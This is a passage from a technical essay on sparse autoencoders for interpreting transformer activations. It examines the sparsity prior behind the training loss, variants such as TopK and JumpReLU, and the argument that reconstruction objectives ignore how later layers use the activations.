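# Sparse coding of transformer activations: the sparsity assumption and the neglect of downstream computation

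## How sparse coding is applied to a transformer's activations

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, produces long vectors of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, use sparse coding to write each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned collection called a dictionary. They hope that each direction stands for one concept the model uses. Most researchers now compute this sum with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that they train on the transformer's activations after the transformer has finished training.

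### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. At every layer it holds a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes where these vectors come from. Each token starts as an embedding, a fixed vector that the model looks up, which a series of blocks then updates. Each block has an attention layer, whose heads move information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes each position separately. Both layers take their input from the residual stream, the running vector at each position, and add their output back into it. At any depth, the residual stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, an output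 layer converts it into a score for every possible next token.

A layer "reads" the residual stream by multiplying its vector by a weight matrix. Any attention head, MLP layer or output layer that takes an activation as input is a downstream reader of that activation. Different readers have different matrices, so they can depend on different parts of the same vector.

Each component that reads from the residual stream first multiplies it by a matrix, so the stream's individual coordinates have no special standing. If we rotated the whole space and all the matrices to match, the model would behave identically. Inside an MLP layer, however, the network applies a simple function to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. These coordinates are the layer's neurons, and they are at least candidates for meaningful units.

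Most neurons in language models are hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their activity reveals little about what the model is doing, because it could be a response to any of several unrelated inputs.

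Researchers look for directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in Korean or a word being a verb. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. In the best-known example, which comes from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Under the hypothesis, a feature can be a complicated function of the text, as long as the map from feature strengths to the activation vector is linear.

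The word "feature" is less precisely defined than the mathematics around it. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three working definitions and commit to none, though they lean towards defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

### Superposition

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents far more than 512 properties of text. The shortage of dimensions seems especially severe in the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the first 25 layers have about 100 neurons for every dimension available to pass on their results.

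The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only almost perpendicular. This causes interference, where one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. Interference stays low if few features are active at once. The hypothesis would also account for polysemantic neurons, since some neurons must take part in several features if there are more features than neurons, although researchers dispute how much of the observed mixing it explains.

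Elhage and colleagues tested whether a network would learn such an arrangement. Their toy model receives a vector x of n idealised features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h = Wx of length m, then approximates the original features as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a learned bias. Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters set.

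The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the network gives the features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, with no bias. If the first feature has the value 0.8 and the second is off, then h = 0.8. The network reconstructs 0.8 for the first feature and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 for the second, and both are right. If the two features are on together at 0.8 and 0.5, then h = 0.3, the network outputs 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. When each feature is on 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, this collision happens once in 400 inputs, so storing both features produces less error on average than dropping one. This works because the ReLU removes the negative interference. A linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

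The same logic produced more complex patterns in trained networks. A network with 5 dimensions and 20 features of declining importance kept only the five most important features when all features were always on. As the experimenters made the features sparser, the network began to store more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each on 5 per cent of the time, formed a regular pentagon.

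These results show that superposition can arise through ordinary training and is useful when features are sparse. But the experimenters built the sparsity into the data, so the results don't show that a language model's features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Training a sparse autoencoder

If a language model stores its features in superposition and few of them are active at a time, it should be possible to recover their directions from activations alone. The researcher first chooses a site in the model, which can be the residual stream after some layer, the neurons of one MLP layer, or the output of an attention layer. The researcher then freezes the model's weights, runs the model over a large body of text and saves the activation at that site for every token. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable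 Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used between 5 and 50 million activations per autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, after finding that more data gave latents that looked sharper and more interpretable to them.

The autoencoder then has two parts. Its encoder takes an activation x and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ),

where Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights and the two b terms are learned biases. Each entry of f belongs to one latent, a unit of the autoencoder. A latent is active when its entry is above zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as

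x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … ,

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the dictionary directions, one per latent. There are usually more latents than dimensions. In the experiments by Bricken and colleagues the dictionary for a 512-neuron layer ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions.

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following cost small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, which measures the total size of the latents and is weighted by α. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with twice as many latents as dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part, which would reveal nothing about the activations. With the penalty, using a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error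 by more than it adds to the penalty. Researchers also fix the length of the dictionary directions at one, since otherwise the network could shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the latents tiny and the directions long. Later designs replace the L1 penalty with other rules, such as keeping only the k largest latents, but *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) still presents the L1 penalty as the basic form.

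The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. Raising the sparsity coefficient α lowers L0 and worsens the reconstruction. When Cunningham and colleagues varied α, they got a smooth trade-off, with no bend to indicate the right number of active latents. They took this as some evidence that no single correct sparse decomposition exists, but said that confirming it would need many more experiments. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, as test loss does elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory.

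A trained dictionary is a list of unlabelled directions. Researchers usually label a latent by collecting the passages of text that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. Cunningham and colleagues automated this with a method from OpenAI. They gave GPT-4 five strongly activating fragments, and it proposed a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on ten other fragments, half of them strongly activating and half random. The correlation between predicted and actual activity is the latent's interpretability score. A readable label can still predict its latent's activity poorly. Of the first five latents in one dictionary, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a latent for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

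Every term in the training loss is computed from the saved activations, and none depends on how later layers use them. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they make "no use of the downstream effects" of the directions. They consider this an advantage because effects left out of training can later serve as a check on the result.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A small example with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows what the penalty does. The vectors are d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2) and d₃ = (−½, −√3/2), and they sum to zero. Elhage and colleagues give this layout as the best one for three equally important, equally sparse features in two dimensions.

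The code (1, 0, 0), meaning one unit of d₁ and nothing else, reconstructs the activation (1, 0) exactly. So does (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), because adding half a unit of all three directions changes nothing. The same is true of (1 + c, c, c) for every positive c. Since the reconstruction error is zero for all these codes, it can't be used to choose between them. The L1 penalty is 1 for the first code and 1 + 3c for the others, so minimizing it selects (1, 0, 0).

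Whether that is the right answer depends on how the activation came about. If the network had all three features on, at strengths 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the method would still return only one. A better optimiser would not fix this, because the activation is the same vector whether one feature or all three were on. The method chooses one feature because of the sparsity prior, which is the assumption, made before looking at the data, that only a few features are active in any one activation.

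Sparse coding in the strict sense holds the dictionary fixed and runs an optimisation for each vector to find the coefficients that minimise the loss, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes its coefficients in a single pass through the encoder. In the same plane, suppose the encoder takes the dot product of x with each dictionary direction and applies the ReLU. For (1, 0), the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU gives the correct code, (1, 0, 0). For (−1, 0), which equals d₂ + d₃, the dot products are −1, ½ and ½, so the encoder returns (0, ½, ½) and the decoder rebuilds only half the vector. An optimiser with a very small sparsity penalty would get close to the exact code, (0, 1, 1).

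Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic optimisation methods but chose a cruder encoder with one matrix and a ReLU, partly because an autoencoder can handle billions of activations. They were also concerned that a powerful optimiser might recover features that are present in an activation in some mathematical sense but that the model itself cannot extract. Their encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should have about the same power. This argument already depends on what later layers can do with an activation, but it constrains only the encoder's form. The encoder may still pick out directions that no layer of the model uses.

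### From image patches to language models

The method began in neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, wanted to explain why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, localised edges at particular angles. They conjectured that natural images have "sparse structure", so that a few descriptors from a large set suffice for any one image. Their objective had the same two parts as today's, squared reconstruction error and a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. They first tested the algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, and it recovered those components. They then trained 192 basis functions on 16 by 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the functions were localised, oriented edges at different scales. Principal component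 analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, had not produced such functions.

A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997), concentrated on codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, where the elements overlap as the three directions above do. Olshausen and Field could compare the learned functions with physiologists' existing measurements of how real cells respond. Interpretability researchers mostly lack such an outside standard, because nobody has an independent list of a language model's features.

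Yun, Chen, Olshausen and colleagues (2021) brought the method to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They learned one dictionary for all the layers of a frozen BERT, a 12-layer language model with 768-dimensional activations. For each vector, they used sparse coding in the strict sense, finding the coefficients with up to 1,000 steps of an iterative algorithm called FISTA. They named the directions transformer factors and labelled each one based on the passages where its coefficient was highest.

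In the input layer, one factor responded to the word "left" in any sense. By layer 4 it followed the sense of departing, and its coefficient alone separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, about level with the 96.3 of a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Other factors were hard to anticipate, such as one that responded to measurements converted in brackets, like inches followed by centimetres. Yun and colleagues also wrote test sentences to probe a factor for strings of consecutive adjectives. Its activation was 9.5 on an original passage, 8.2 after they swapped in negative adjectives and zero on an unrelated sentence. This is decent evidence that the factors follow patterns in text, but the tests don't show whether BERT uses the factors, because they all concern what activates them.

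Cunningham and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They compared the latents with the individual coordinates of the activations, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). ICA looks for directions whose coefficients are distributed as differently from a bell curve as possible. The latents had clearly higher interpretability scores in the early layers, but their advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4 of the smaller model, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the improvement was minimal. The team suggested that the scoring method may be part of the reason, since features in late layers are often easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the method does not measure.

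The researchers also tested how changing latents affects the model's output. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone. The researchers changed latents in the residual stream to the values those latents had on a sentence with a different name in Bob's place, then measured how closely the model's predictions matched its predictions for that other sentence. Getting equally close took fewer changes with SAE latents than with PCA components, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. In another test, removing a latent that was active on apostrophes mostly lowered the score of the token "s", as expected from words like "let's". So at least some latents affect the output in ways that fit their labels.

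In the same paper's weakest result, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about the next token, roughly as the number of equally likely candidates, so the increase shows that the reconstructions left out much of the information the later layers used. The team proposed training future autoencoders to minimise the change in the model's output instead of the error in the activation.

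Bricken and colleagues published their study a few weeks later, using a much simpler model and examining it far more thoroughly. The transformer had one layer, with 512 MLP neurons, and most of the analysis covers a single dictionary of 4,096 latents. They argue that a typical latent in it is interpretable, that several are specific causal units with no matching neuron, and that together the latents account for a non-trivial part of what the MLP layer does. They also set out criteria for a good decomposition, none of which is directly part of the training loss. People should be able to say when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, these two descriptions should agree, and the features should cover a significant share of the layer's function.

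Bricken and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether models are composed of features in some fundamental sense or whether features are a convenient description that researchers impose afterwards. They do find it telling that similar features appear in separately trained models.

The evidence since then has to settle two separate questions. The first is whether the sparsity assumption is true of these activations, so that the code with the fewest active directions also matches how the activation arose. The second is whether a code that describes an activation well also explains what the model does with it. An autoencoder might find the features of the activations, the units that best describe their statistics, and still miss the features of the model, the units it computes with.

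## What the sparsity assumption says mathematically

Researchers need an exact statement of the sparsity assumption to check whether it holds for a language model's activations. One way to derive it is to ask what must be true of the activations for the usual training loss to be the right loss to minimise. Olshausen and Field did this for images, and Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) extend their argument to sparse autoencoders in *Priors in Time*.

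### The loss as a most probable estimate

Suppose each activation arises as

x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + noise,

where the d's are the dictionary directions, the f's are unknown coefficients and the noise in every coordinate is Gaussian with variance s². Write x̂ for the sum without the noise. The probability of x, given the coefficients, is then proportional to

exp(−‖x − x̂‖² / 2s²).

Suppose also that each coefficient follows a Laplace distribution of scale b, independently of the others. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Before anyone has seen x, the probability of a whole set of coefficients is proportional to

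exp(−(|f₁| + |f₂| + …) / b).

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to the product of these two expressions. The most probable code, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, maximises the product and therefore minimises its negative logarithm. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by s² gives

½‖x − x̂‖² + (s²/b)(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

Doubling this gives the loss from the previous section, with α = 2s²/b. Under this model, the penalty weight α should therefore be large when the activations are noisy or when typical coefficients are small. A ReLU allows no negative latents, so a sparse autoencoder uses only the positive half of the Laplace distribution, but the formula stays the same.

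Training also has to find the dictionary. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, describes this step as choosing the directions that make the data most likely given the single most probable code for each data point. A fuller Bayesian method would average over all the codes that could have produced each data point, which would require far more computation.

### What the model takes for granted

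The formula for x allows only additive directions. As *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out, every reconstruction therefore lies in a cone, the set of points reachable by adding non-negative amounts of a few directions. A single latent can't represent a feature whose values run around a circle, as the days of the week seem to in some models, so a group of latents has to cover it. The noise term has the same variance in every direction, so an error of a given size carries the same penalty whichever way it points.

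The prior has one factor per latent, all with the same scale b, so it treats "this text is in French" and "this text mentions Paris" as independent and gives every latent the same typical strength.

Training also adds up the loss over tokens, so the prior has a separate factor for each token. Lubana and colleagues conclude that the number of active features should follow the same distribution at every position in a document, whatever the surrounding text. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, prove a related result for image models, where the tokens are small patches of a picture. Shuffling the patches' activations together with their codes leaves the loss unchanged. Similarly, if a language model processes a novel in the normal order and someone then scrambles the saved activations, the autoencoder's loss stays the same.

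The standard prior doesn't prevent latents from being correlated, because the data can outweigh it, and an activation may already carry a lot of information about its context. But the loss doesn't reward a code for fitting with its neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share latents, and recovered the known concepts in synthetic data better in 288 of 300 settings. They had generated the data with that kind of neighbour structure, so the result is evidence that a matching prior helps, but it doesn't show how badly the standard prior fits a language model. The measurements on real text discussed later bear on that question.

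### The penalty as a stand-in for counting

Many researchers don't take the Laplace prior literally. They want the code with the fewest active latents, and use the L1 penalty as a substitute because the number of active latents is hard to minimise directly. There are more than 10²⁹ ways to choose ten latents from a dictionary of 4,096, too many to try. With the dictionary fixed, the L1 problem is convex, so an optimiser won't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

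*Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) gives a good reason to prefer this reading. A Laplace distribution is continuous, so a draw from it is almost never exactly zero. If a language model's coefficients really came from one, all 4,096 latents would be active on every token. The exact zeros in a sparse code come from the penalty's corner at zero, combined with the choice to report only the most probable code. For a prior to produce exact zeros, it has to put nonzero probability on zero and spread the rest over other values, as a "spike and slab" prior does. The same monograph notes that the Lasso (squared error with an L1 penalty) poorly estimates coefficients that do follow a Laplace distribution.

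*Representation Learning* adds that the same training criterion is compatible with other Bayesian interpretations. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* (2013) makes a similar point to defend sparse methods against some cosmologists, who had criticised the methods because the L1 penalty looks like a Laplace prior. The paper argues that this resemblance can lead to misleading conclusions.

This defence seems right. Showing that real coefficients don't follow a Laplace distribution would not refute sparse coding. But the counting view keeps most of the other assumptions. A count of active latents is also summed over tokens, which is all the shuffling result requires. The directions still combine additively. And someone who minimises the count still needs a reason to think the code with the fewest active latents is the one that produced the activation.

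### Shrinkage

The two readings also differ on whether the L1 penalty's best-known side effect is an error. Take a single unit direction with a true coefficient of 1.0, no noise, and a penalty weight of 0.2. The loss is

½(1 − f)² + 0.2f.

At f = 1.0 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.20. The loss reaches its minimum at f = 0.8, where it is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, so the estimate is 0.8 even though the direction is exactly right. The penalty subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient above 0.2 and sets smaller ones to zero. This hardly matters for a coefficient of 5.0, which becomes 4.8, but it reduces 0.3 to 0.1. The missing 0.2 is an error if the penalty is only a substitute for counting nonzero coefficients, but under a true Laplace prior, 0.8 would be the most probable value given the noise level that the penalty weight implies.

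*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on trained autoencoders by keeping the decoder and the choice of active latents fixed and re-optimising the latents' strengths to reduce reconstruction error. The strengths rose on average in an L1-trained ReLU autoencoder, as they should if the penalty had shrunk them, but not in a TopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty. Re-optimising the strengths improved both the reconstruction and the language model's next-token predictions, but it closed only part of the gap between the two types of autoencoder. The L1 penalty probably also affects which latents become active and which directions the autoencoder learns.

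A penalty on the number of active latents instead leaves large coefficients at their true size. If each active latent adds 0.2 to the loss, coefficients below about 0.63 go to zero and the rest are unchanged. Dropping the coefficient of 1.0 would add ½ in reconstruction error, while keeping it adds 0.2, so the best estimate is the full 1.0.

### Rules that replace the L1 penalty

The newer rules mostly work by controlling how many latents are active. For example, with a dictionary of four latents, the encoder might produce the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 on token A, and 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on token B, before any selection.

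TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the others to zero. With k = 2, it keeps 0.9 and 0.8 on token A and 0.6 and 0.2 on token B. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the rule as a fast approximation to a sparse coding algorithm, and Gao and colleagues brought it to large language models. They call the fixed count "likely suboptimal", since some tokens presumably need more latents than others.

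BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active latents per token. With an average of two, it keeps the four largest values in the batch, which gives token A three latents and token B one. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and zeroes any value below it. If every threshold were 0.5, it would keep the same latents as BatchTopK here, but the latents it kept for token A wouldn't depend on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU autoencoders usually train with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. Because a threshold switches a latent on or off abruptly, training has to use an approximate gradient.

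Matryoshka training, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed for sparse autoencoders, orders the latents in the dictionary and divides them into nested sets. The smallest set contains only the first latents, each larger set includes the previous one, and the largest is the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the sets, so each set is trained to reconstruct the activation as well as possible without the later latents. One aim is to reduce feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers.

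Lubana and colleagues derive the priors behind the first four rules in the table. The Matryoshka row describes what its training objective favours.

| Rule | Number of active latents | Strength of the active latents |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | No exact zeros in the prior itself | Small values more likely, with one Laplace scale for all latents |
| TopK | Exactly k on every token | All values in a range equally likely |
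| BatchTopK | Varies by token, with an average of k | All values in a range equally likely |
| JumpReLU with an L0 penalty | Varies by token, with no fixed average | All values in a range equally likely |
| Matryoshka training | Depends on the sparsity rule it is combined with | Depends on that rule too, but a few general latents should explain much of the activation and finer ones should add detail |

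The flat distribution over strengths removes the shrinkage. In the first four priors, however, any two sets of active latents of the same size are equally likely, so replacing L1 with a better rule leaves the independence assumption in place. All four also treat tokens as interchangeable.

### The shapes that an encoder can pick out

The priors in the table leave out the encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder adds its own assumptions. They describe its last step as a projection, which replaces a vector with the nearest point in an allowed set. For ReLU, that set contains all vectors without negative entries. TopK also requires that at most k entries be above zero.

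The allowed set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU latent is active wherever w·x plus a bias exceeds zero, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent's active region has the same shape. A single latent of either kind can therefore match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept's activations from all the others. A TopK latent is active only when its value is among the k largest, so the regions are wedges that fan out from a point. Concepts then have to differ in angle, and because k is fixed, they should all need about the same number of dimensions.

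Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data where each concept was a cluster of points. In two dimensions, some clusters were so close to the centre that no straight line could separate them from the others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 on one that it couldn't. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space had between 6 and 126 dimensions each. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only once k exceeded that cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more latents on clusters with more dimensions.

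The team also built an encoder, SpaDE, that uses distances to learned reference points and lets the number of active latents vary. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. They don't claim it is the best design, since it only replaces the old assumptions with the assumption that distance separates concepts. In a companion article, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), they conclude that the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity can't show which autoencoder extracts concepts better.

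As Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge, each point in these clusters belongs to only one concept. Under the superposition hypothesis, an activation is instead a sum of several features. The 0.5 ceiling therefore may not apply to language models, but the limit on the shape of a ReLU latent's active region does, because it follows from the encoder's formula.

Lubana and colleagues prove a related limit for features that vary smoothly in several dimensions. With a fixed set of K active latents, a linear decoder can only reach a K-dimensional region. If the activations near some point fill more than K dimensions, the autoencoder has to switch latents between neighbouring points to keep its error low. Two almost identical activations can then have different codes, and the smooth structure is no longer visible in the latents.

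### When the code and the dictionary are unique

Even with additive directions and the right geometry, an activation could have several equally sparse codes. Whether it does depends on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them equals zero without all the weights being zero. If an activation has an exact code with fewer active latents than half the spark, no other exact code has as few. If one did, subtracting one code from the other would give weights that are not all zero, on fewer directions than the spark, whose weighted sum is zero. This would contradict the definition of the spark.

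The three directions from the earlier example have a spark of 3, since any two are independent but all three sum to zero. The guarantee therefore covers only codes with one active latent. Codes with two can fail, since d₂ + d₃ equals −d₁. A ReLU prevents this particular failure by ruling out the negative coefficient. In n dimensions any n + 1 directions are dependent, so the guarantee covers at most n/2 active latents, or 256 for a 512-dimensional activation.

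Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical because it means checking every subset. Coherence, written μ, is easier to compute. It is the largest absolute dot product between any two different unit directions. Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that a code with k active latents is the sparsest one possible, and unique, if k < ½(1 + 1/μ). Makhzani and Frey quote this bound without the factor of one half, but that can't be right, because the three directions have μ = ½, so their version would cover codes with up to three active latents, including the one that just failed. With μ = 0.1, the correct bound allows five active latents. If even one pair of directions in an enormous dictionary has a dot product of 0.5, it allows only one. Codes can be unique without meeting these conditions, but the conditions don't offer much reassurance for large dictionaries.

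Recovering the dictionary itself is harder. It can only be unique up to the order and scaling of its directions. A theorem by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) guarantees this uniqueness for noiseless data with sufficiently sparse codes, but it requires several examples of every possible set of k active latents. For ten active latents out of 4,096, there are more than 10²⁹ such sets, but Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations. Later theorems need less data, but they still require some variety in which latents are active together.

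Two features that always occur together show why. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions. Suppose the features have perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂ and always have the same strength t. A single latent pointing along d₁ + d₂ reconstructs their contribution perfectly. Sparsity favours this merged code over the true one, because it has one active latent instead of two and an L1 penalty of about 1.41t instead of 2t.

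If both features are always on but their strengths vary independently, one latent can no longer reconstruct every activation. Two latents can, but they needn't point along the true directions. Any pair works if all the activations lie between the two latents, and the L1 penalty is lowest for the pair with the smallest angle. When neither feature ever gets close to zero, that angle is smaller than the one between the true directions, and each latent is a mixture of both features. Sparsity can identify the true directions only because some activations contain one feature without the other.

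### Why one pass can miss the best code

A unique best code is only useful if the encoder finds it. Makhzani and Frey proved that a TopK encoder that keeps the k largest dot products with the dictionary directions finds the right latents in a single pass if kμ is at most half the ratio of the weakest active coefficient to the strongest. With μ = 0.1 and equal strengths, the condition covers up to five active latents, about as many as the uniqueness theorem does. If the strongest coefficient is five times the weakest, the condition covers only codes with one active latent. A code with more may still be the unique best one, but a single pass is not guaranteed to find it.

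Researchers call the extra loss from this shortcut the amortisation gap. Mencattini and colleagues, following O'Neill and colleagues (2025), define it as the loss of the encoder's code minus the lowest loss any code could achieve with the same dictionary.

In the earlier example with three directions, the dot-product encoder returned the code (0, ½, ½) for the activation (−1, 0), which equals d₂ + d₃. With squared error and an L1 weight of 0.1, this code has a loss of 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35. The best code is (0, 0.9, 0.9), with a loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, so the gap is 0.16.

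Better weights can't fully fix this. Suppose the penalty is negligible and a one-layer ReLU encoder has to return the right code for each of the three directions and each sum of two. Before the ReLU, the second latent has the value w·x + c, with weights w and bias c. That value must be 1 at d₂, at d₁ + d₂ and at d₂ + d₃. Because the directions sum to zero, the last two points are −d₃ and −d₁, and the three conditions force w = 0 and c = 1. But then the latent is active everywhere, including at d₁ and d₃, where it should be off. An optimiser gets all six codes right because it chooses the latents jointly. When d₁ already accounts for an activation, the optimiser leaves the other latents at zero. *Representation Learning* calls this "explaining away", and a one-layer ReLU encoder can't do it because it computes each latent separately.

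The gap measures how well the encoder solves the sparse coding problem, which may not be the right problem. Bricken and colleagues preferred a weak encoder, which suggests that a smaller gap isn't necessarily better for interpretability.

### Sparsity without limit, and description length

Fewer active latents are not always better. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an unlimited dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent (an L0 of 1). If the latents' directions cover the whole space densely, one latent pointing in the activation's direction is enough. But they call such a dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

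The limit is easy to approach in a plane. With 360 directions one degree apart, every activation is within half a degree of one of them, so a single latent can reconstruct it with an error below 1 per cent of its length. The latents would then give only the approximate angle of each activation, and wouldn't show that the data were built from three directions. In hundreds of dimensions this would take far more latents than any real autoencoder has, but milder versions do occur. Makhzani and Frey found that when k was too small early in training, individual units were assigned to groups of training examples, much as in clustering. Mencattini and colleagues cite earlier work of theirs in which the dictionary with the best reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity can have latents that mix several concepts.

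*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes a different objective. It treats the latents as a message that describes the activation, and applies the minimum description length principle, which favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to communicate at a given accuracy. If the receiver already has the dictionary, identifying one latent out of 4,096 takes 12 bits. If its strength takes another 8, describing ten active latents takes 200 bits, whereas sending all 512 neuron values at 8 bits each would take 4,096. By this measure, a description can be too sparse as well as too dense. The one-latent solution has only one active latent to identify, but if covering the space takes 2³⁰⁰ latents, identifying that one takes 300 bits, which is more than the ten-latent description needs.

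*Universal Regularizers For Robust Sparse Coding and Modeling* (2010) shows that sparse coding can be derived either as a most probable estimate, as in the Bayesian reading, or as the shortest code, because an efficient code uses fewer bits for more probable outcomes. The two problems are identical for a fixed dictionary but differ when researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes. Under TopK's prior, every set of k latents is equally likely, so the probability of any particular set falls as the dictionary grows. Training ignores this term because it is constant for a given dictionary, but it is why the one-latent solution needs a long code.

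Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. Latents for substantial line segments gave shorter descriptions than latents for whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. They also argue that short descriptions aren't enough for interpretability, because people should be able to understand each latent without knowing which others are active. Line segments are a sensible way to divide up digits, and people can judge that by eye. But if two dictionaries describe a language model's activations in the same number of bits, description length gives no reason to prefer either, even if the next layer computes with the directions in only one of them.

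## The argument that the method ignores the layers that read the activations

The usual training loss gives no such reason either, because neither its reconstruction term nor its sparsity term depends on how later layers use the activation. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still describes the loss with these two terms.

Two language models could share their first ten layers and differ in every later one. On the same text, both would produce the same activations at layer 10, so autoencoders trained on those activations with the same settings and random seed would learn the same dictionary. If the later layers of the two models compute with different directions, this dictionary can't match both.

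Researchers can still check a finished dictionary against the later layers, as Bricken and colleagues intended. Gao and colleagues, for example, test whether removing a single latent changes only a few of the model's output scores. But a check after training can only reject a bad dictionary, not help the autoencoder find a better one.

### Which reconstruction errors matter

Let L(x) be the language model's loss as a function of the activation at one site, with everything else fixed. If the reconstruction replaces x and differs from it by a small error e, then

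L(x + e) ≈ L(x) + g·e + ½eᵀHe.

The gradient g describes how quickly the loss changes as x moves in each direction, and the curvature matrix H describes how quickly the gradient changes. The autoencoder measures the same error by its squared length, eᵀe, which gives every direction equal weight. For the two measures to agree in general, the gradient term would have to average to zero over tokens and the curvature would have to be the same in every direction. There is no obvious reason to expect equal curvature in a trained network, because its weight matrices amplify some directions and shrink others.

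The two measures can disagree badly even in two dimensions. Suppose an activation has strength a along direction A and an independent strength b along a perpendicular direction B. Both strengths have mean zero, with variance 100 for a and 1 for b, and the only downstream computation that uses the activation is 0.01a + 10b.

| Direction the autoencoder drops | Squared error in the activation | Squared error in the reader's output |
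|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 |
| B | 1 | 10² × 1 = 100 |

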